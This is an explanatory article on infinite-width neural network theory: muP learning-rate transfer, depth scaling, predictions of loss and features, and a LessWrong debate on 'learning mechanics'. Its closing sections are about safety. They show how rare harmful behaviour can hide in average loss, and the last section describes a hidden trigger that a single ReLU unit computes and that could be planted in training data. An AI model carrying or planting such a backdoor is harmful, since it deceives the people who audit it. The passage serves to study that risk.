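Infinite-width theory has one clear practical use, which is to let developers tune a small network and reuse the settings in a much larger one. Theorists can also predict some properties of the loss and much of what networks learn on small artificial tasks. They can't predict how a language model will respond in a particular situation. Even a perfect prediction of its average loss could miss rare but dangerous behavior.

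### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The learning rate is the step size of gradient descent. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, training is unstable. The best value usually changes with the network's width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 in the standard way. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across these widths, and the narrowest network's best value worked very badly in the widest.

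Their example of a tiny linear network shows why. Its output is $f(x) = (V\cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ holds $n$ incoming weights of size about 1 and $V$ holds $n$ outgoing weights of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$. One training step adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ depends on the error and the learning rate. The output becomes

$$\bigl(V\cdot U + \theta\,U\cdot U + \theta\,V\cdot V + \theta^2\,U\cdot V\bigr)\,x.$$

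The product $U\cdot U$ is a sum of $n$ squares, so it is about $n$. With a width of 10,000 and $\theta = 0.1$, the second term is about 1,000 and the output explodes. Dividing the learning rate by 10,000 reduces this term to 0.1 but also reduces the third term from 0.1 to 0.00001, so the incoming weights contribute almost nothing to learning.

Maximal update parameterization, or $\mu$P, solves this by giving each kind of weight its own learning rate. In the example, it multiplies the rate for $U$ by $n$, divides the rate for $V$ by $n$, and starts the outgoing weights at a size of $1/n$. The second and third terms are then both about $\theta$ at any width. This extends the mean-field scaling to deep networks. For Adam, an optimizer that moves every weight by about the same amount per step, the rules are:

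| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input (embeddings) | Constant | Constant |
| Between hidden layers | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Output | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |

A hidden unit sums $n$ signals, so each of its weights must change less as $n$ grows. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token. The network looks it up without summing over units, so its learning rate stays the same. If a learning rate of 0.01 is best at a width of 256, the rules reduce it to 0.000625 for the hidden weights at a width of 4,096 and keep it at 0.01 for the embeddings.

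Yang, Hu and colleagues used these two widths to tune a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for good settings on a model with about 40 million parameters, and the search took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The two models also differed in their attention mechanism and numerical precision, so the settings may not explain the whole improvement.

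### Extending the rule to depth

In a residual network with $L$ layers, one can scale the contribution of each block of layers by $L^{-\alpha}$. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) favors $\alpha = 1/2$. But in *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with $\alpha = 1$. At 1.9 billion parameters, this setting reached the same loss as ordinary $\mu$P with 12 percent less computation for the best-shaped models, and 34 percent less for models with 179 layers. They attribute the difference to laziness, meaning that with $\alpha = 1/2$ a very deep network responds almost linearly to changes in any one layer's weights.

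*Spectral Condition for $\mu$P under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. In its theory, $\alpha = 1/2$ suits blocks that apply a single transformation, while $\alpha = 1$ suits blocks that apply several, such as those in transformers. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls transfer across depth uncontested for $\alpha = 1$ and unsettled for other values. In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026), which used a different optimizer, $\alpha = 1$ was again the only tested value at which deeper networks consistently had lower loss. The evidence favors $\alpha = 1$ for choosing a transformer's learning rate, though theorists may still disagree about which infinite-depth limit matters more.

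### Why the rule works outside the limit

The theory behind $\mu$P assumes a fixed number of training steps while the width goes to infinity, but real networks train for many more steps than they have units in a layer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under $\mu$P* (2025) proves, for linear networks only, that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as width grows.

Convergence alone isn't enough to make the method useful, as Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) explain in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. Suppose that the loss at width $n$ is about $n^{-p}$ above its infinite-width value, and the best learning rate is about $n^{-q}$ from its own limit. Near the optimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the learning rate, so a rate tuned at width $n$ costs a very large network about $n^{-2q}$. Tuning a small network beats tuning the large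 one directly if

$$q > p/2.$$

For example, if $p = q = 1$, making the small network four times as wide divides its own loss gap by 4 and the extra loss caused by the learning-rate error by 16.

For a learning rate tuned on a small network to work on a large one, the best learning rate must stabilize at a much smaller network size than the network's function does. If the small network already computed the same function as the large one, nobody would need to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* calls the best learning rate a "macroscopic" variable and the function a "microscopic" detail, but leaves open why the learning rate stabilizes first.

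Ghosh, Wu and Bietti suggest that a few directions in each weight matrix produce most of the fall in loss. In language models of different widths, these directions contributed nearly the same improvement, and that contribution largely determined the best learning rate. The remaining directions helped more in wider networks, especially late in training and on hard examples. Small networks can therefore be a good guide to the best learning rate for a large network, but a poor guide to how it handles difficult inputs. Predictions of the learning rate can also fail, even with $\mu$P. In one artificial task that used it, the best learning rate was stable at smaller widths and then shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192.

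Much of $\mu$P's practical benefit may come from a single rule, its learning rate for the embeddings. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) identified four differences between $\mu$P and the standard recipe for transformers and tested all 16 combinations. When they added only this rule to the standard recipe, hyperparameters transferred about as well as under full $\mu$P. Removing that rule from $\mu$P brought back unstable training. Their models had up to about a billion parameters, and they trained each configuration with only one seed.

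A formula fitted to experiments can also work better than the theory. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, measured the best learning rate for models with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, and found it proportional to $N^{-0.22}D^{-0.35}$. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The models that used this formula scored higher on multiple-choice exams than those that used an extended version of $\mu$P. Under this formula, doubling the data lowers the best learning rate by 22 percent, an effect that the original width theory leaves out. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) identifies longer training as one of the main difficulties for the method.

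### From coarse predictions to specific ones

The table starts with the coarsest predictions and ends with the most specific.

| Prediction | Theory available | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate | Infinite-width scaling rules, given a tuned small network | Settings found with 40 million parameters worked with 6.7 billion |
| Loss | Power laws, usually fitted; exponents calculated in some cases | Exponents from text statistics roughly matched small transformers |
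| Examples needed | Kernel formulas and, for feature learning, the leap rule | Proofs and experiments on artificial targets |
| Onset of a capability | Mean-field transition points for small tasks | Correct onset for a product of 4 inputs out of 35 |
| Internal algorithm | Derivations for tasks with exact symmetry | The waves used in modular addition |
| Response to a given situation | Exact formulas for lazy networks only | Calculated outputs matched 100 wide networks trained on 128 digits |

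For predictions further down the table, theorists need to know more about the task. To predict the learning rate, they need to run an experiment on a small network, which takes little compute. To predict the exponents for language, they need two statistics of the text, one of which comes from a trained model. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings. For modular addition, theorists used the symmetries of the complete addition table, but they would still need a particular network's initial weights to predict its frequencies.

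The last row shows that specific predictions are possible in principle. A lazy network's response to any input follows from its kernel and training examples. Dynamical mean-field theory gives the responses of some very wide networks that learn features, but the calculation is practical only for tiny datasets. Neither method covers a language model that learns features from trillions of tokens.

### What an average loss can hide

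Suppose a language model behaves badly on one input in a million, and each such case adds 10 nats to its loss. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. Ten extra nats mean that the model gave the right answer about 22,000 times less probability.) The average loss rises by only

$$10^{-6}\times 10 = 0.00001.$$

Nobody would notice this on a loss curve. The gap of 0.05 between the two versions of GPT-3 above is 5,000 times as large.

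A larger test set doesn't help much. If the loss on individual inputs has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the square-root rule requires 10 billion inputs to measure the average to within 0.00001. Looking for the behavior itself takes far fewer inputs, if testers can recognize it. Three million random inputs give them a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about 1,000 times a day. For rarer behavior, random testing soon becomes impractical.

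The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's internal structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an event requires three independent conditions, each true for about one input in a million. The event has a probability of $10^{-18}$, so finding it by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total. Like the insurer's estimate, this one depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

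ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a first step, a method that estimates the average output of a wide network with random weights without running the network. Its estimates were more accurate than those from sampling. Statistical methods work best on untrained networks like these. For trained networks, ARC says it still needs, among other things, tools that identify the structure that training adds and a way to handle the inputs that people actually send.

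### The debate over learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues argue for theories at the coarse end of the table. They call the emerging field "learning mechanics" and want it to make testable predictions about averages over many weights and examples. They compare this field to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they add a psychology of networks, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Among other things, they hope learning mechanics will greatly reduce tuning, provide better tools for designing datasets and give safety research a foundation.

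They also respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, arguing that deep learning's practical success is recent and that researchers can now test ideas quickly. They answer those who think language models are too complicated for a theory by arguing that partial theories such as $\mu$P are already useful. They accept that a theory of the physics won't explain a model's high-level behavior by itself, and expect interpretability to connect the two.

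*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, finds the case for usefulness weak. The reviewer says learning mechanics has mostly explained what researchers already knew. The reviewer accepts $\mu$P as an exception but says researchers can also find its rules by experiment or with a toy model. The linear network above supports this point, although solving a toy model is also a form of theory. The reviewer's more serious objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm in any particular network, so it can't be used for auditing. The work on modular addition partly answers this, since theorists did derive the kind of algorithm that networks learn. But an auditor has to examine one network, and knowing what is typical across seeds may not settle whether that network is safe.

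In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same reviewer partly retracted the criticism. After rereading the papers behind $\mu$P, the reviewer concluded that mean-field theory had made cumulative progress and had made predictions that were confirmed. The reviewer still saw no established theory of which features a network learns. Commenters agreed that $\mu$P by itself has little to do with safety.

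One commenter on the first review argued that the missing part is a theory of data. If sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the important complexity is probably in the text those models learn from. The commenter compared this with physics, where almost any substance can behave like a gas, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks depends on its details. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a related argument about safety. Developers try to control a model's behavior through its training data, which shape its internal structure only indirectly, so they need to understand the steps in between.

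The reviewer replied that data alone can't explain generalization, because the learning method matters too, and asked why a theory of data would be any more useful in practice. Experiments by Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran support the reviewer's first point, because a network improved faster with more data than its infinite-width kernel did on the same images. The table also supports the commenter, since most of its predictions required knowledge of the data. Simon and colleagues say the field needs both kinds of theory.

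### A safety argument from infinite width

Some arguments about AI safety rely on what random or infinitely wide networks tend to compute. These arguments can be used to judge which function a system has learned when it has behaved well on all its training data. That record alone doesn't settle the question, because many functions fit it, including some that produce bad behaviour in situations the data don't cover.

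1. A network with random weights has some probability of computing each function.
2. Training chooses among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to these probabilities, as Bayesian inference would.
3. The probabilities favor simple functions.
4. Researchers can therefore predict untested behavior by asking which function is simpler.

On the second step, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* concludes that it almost is. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post about alignment, uses infinite-width theory to describe which functions networks favor. It warns that "simple" can't mean having a short program, because parity has a very short program but is hard for networks to learn.

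Even at infinite width, Bayesian inference and gradient descent don't give the same predictions in general. Bayesian inference uses the kernel $K$ of the random network's outputs, while gradient descent uses the neural tangent kernel. With one hidden layer and squared error, the two methods agree if only the outgoing weights are trained. Experiments in which both reach similar accuracy don't rule out differences that matter here, because accuracy is an average and the argument is about situations that may be rare.

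The infinite-width kernel can also give false reassurance that a wide network could hardly learn a harmful behavior. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the behavior would appear only when 20 particular inputs are all $+1$. This trigger occurs for about one random input in a million. Written as a sum of products, like the staircase target, it has about a million terms, and a typical term involves about ten inputs. There are 17 trillion possible products of ten inputs out of 100. By the budget rule, a kernel that treats all inputs alike and trains on 400,000 random examples can reproduce less than 1 percent of the trigger's power.

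Yet a single ReLU unit can compute the trigger exactly:

$$\phi(x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_{20} - 19).$$

The unit outputs 1 when all 20 inputs are $+1$ and 0 otherwise. Training might never produce this unit, since random examples almost never contain the trigger. But someone could plant such examples in the training data, and then the kernel calculation wouldn't apply, because it assumes random inputs. The infinite-width result supports the reassuring conclusion for a wide network that trains lazily on random data, but not for a language model, which learns features from text that nobody has fully checked.
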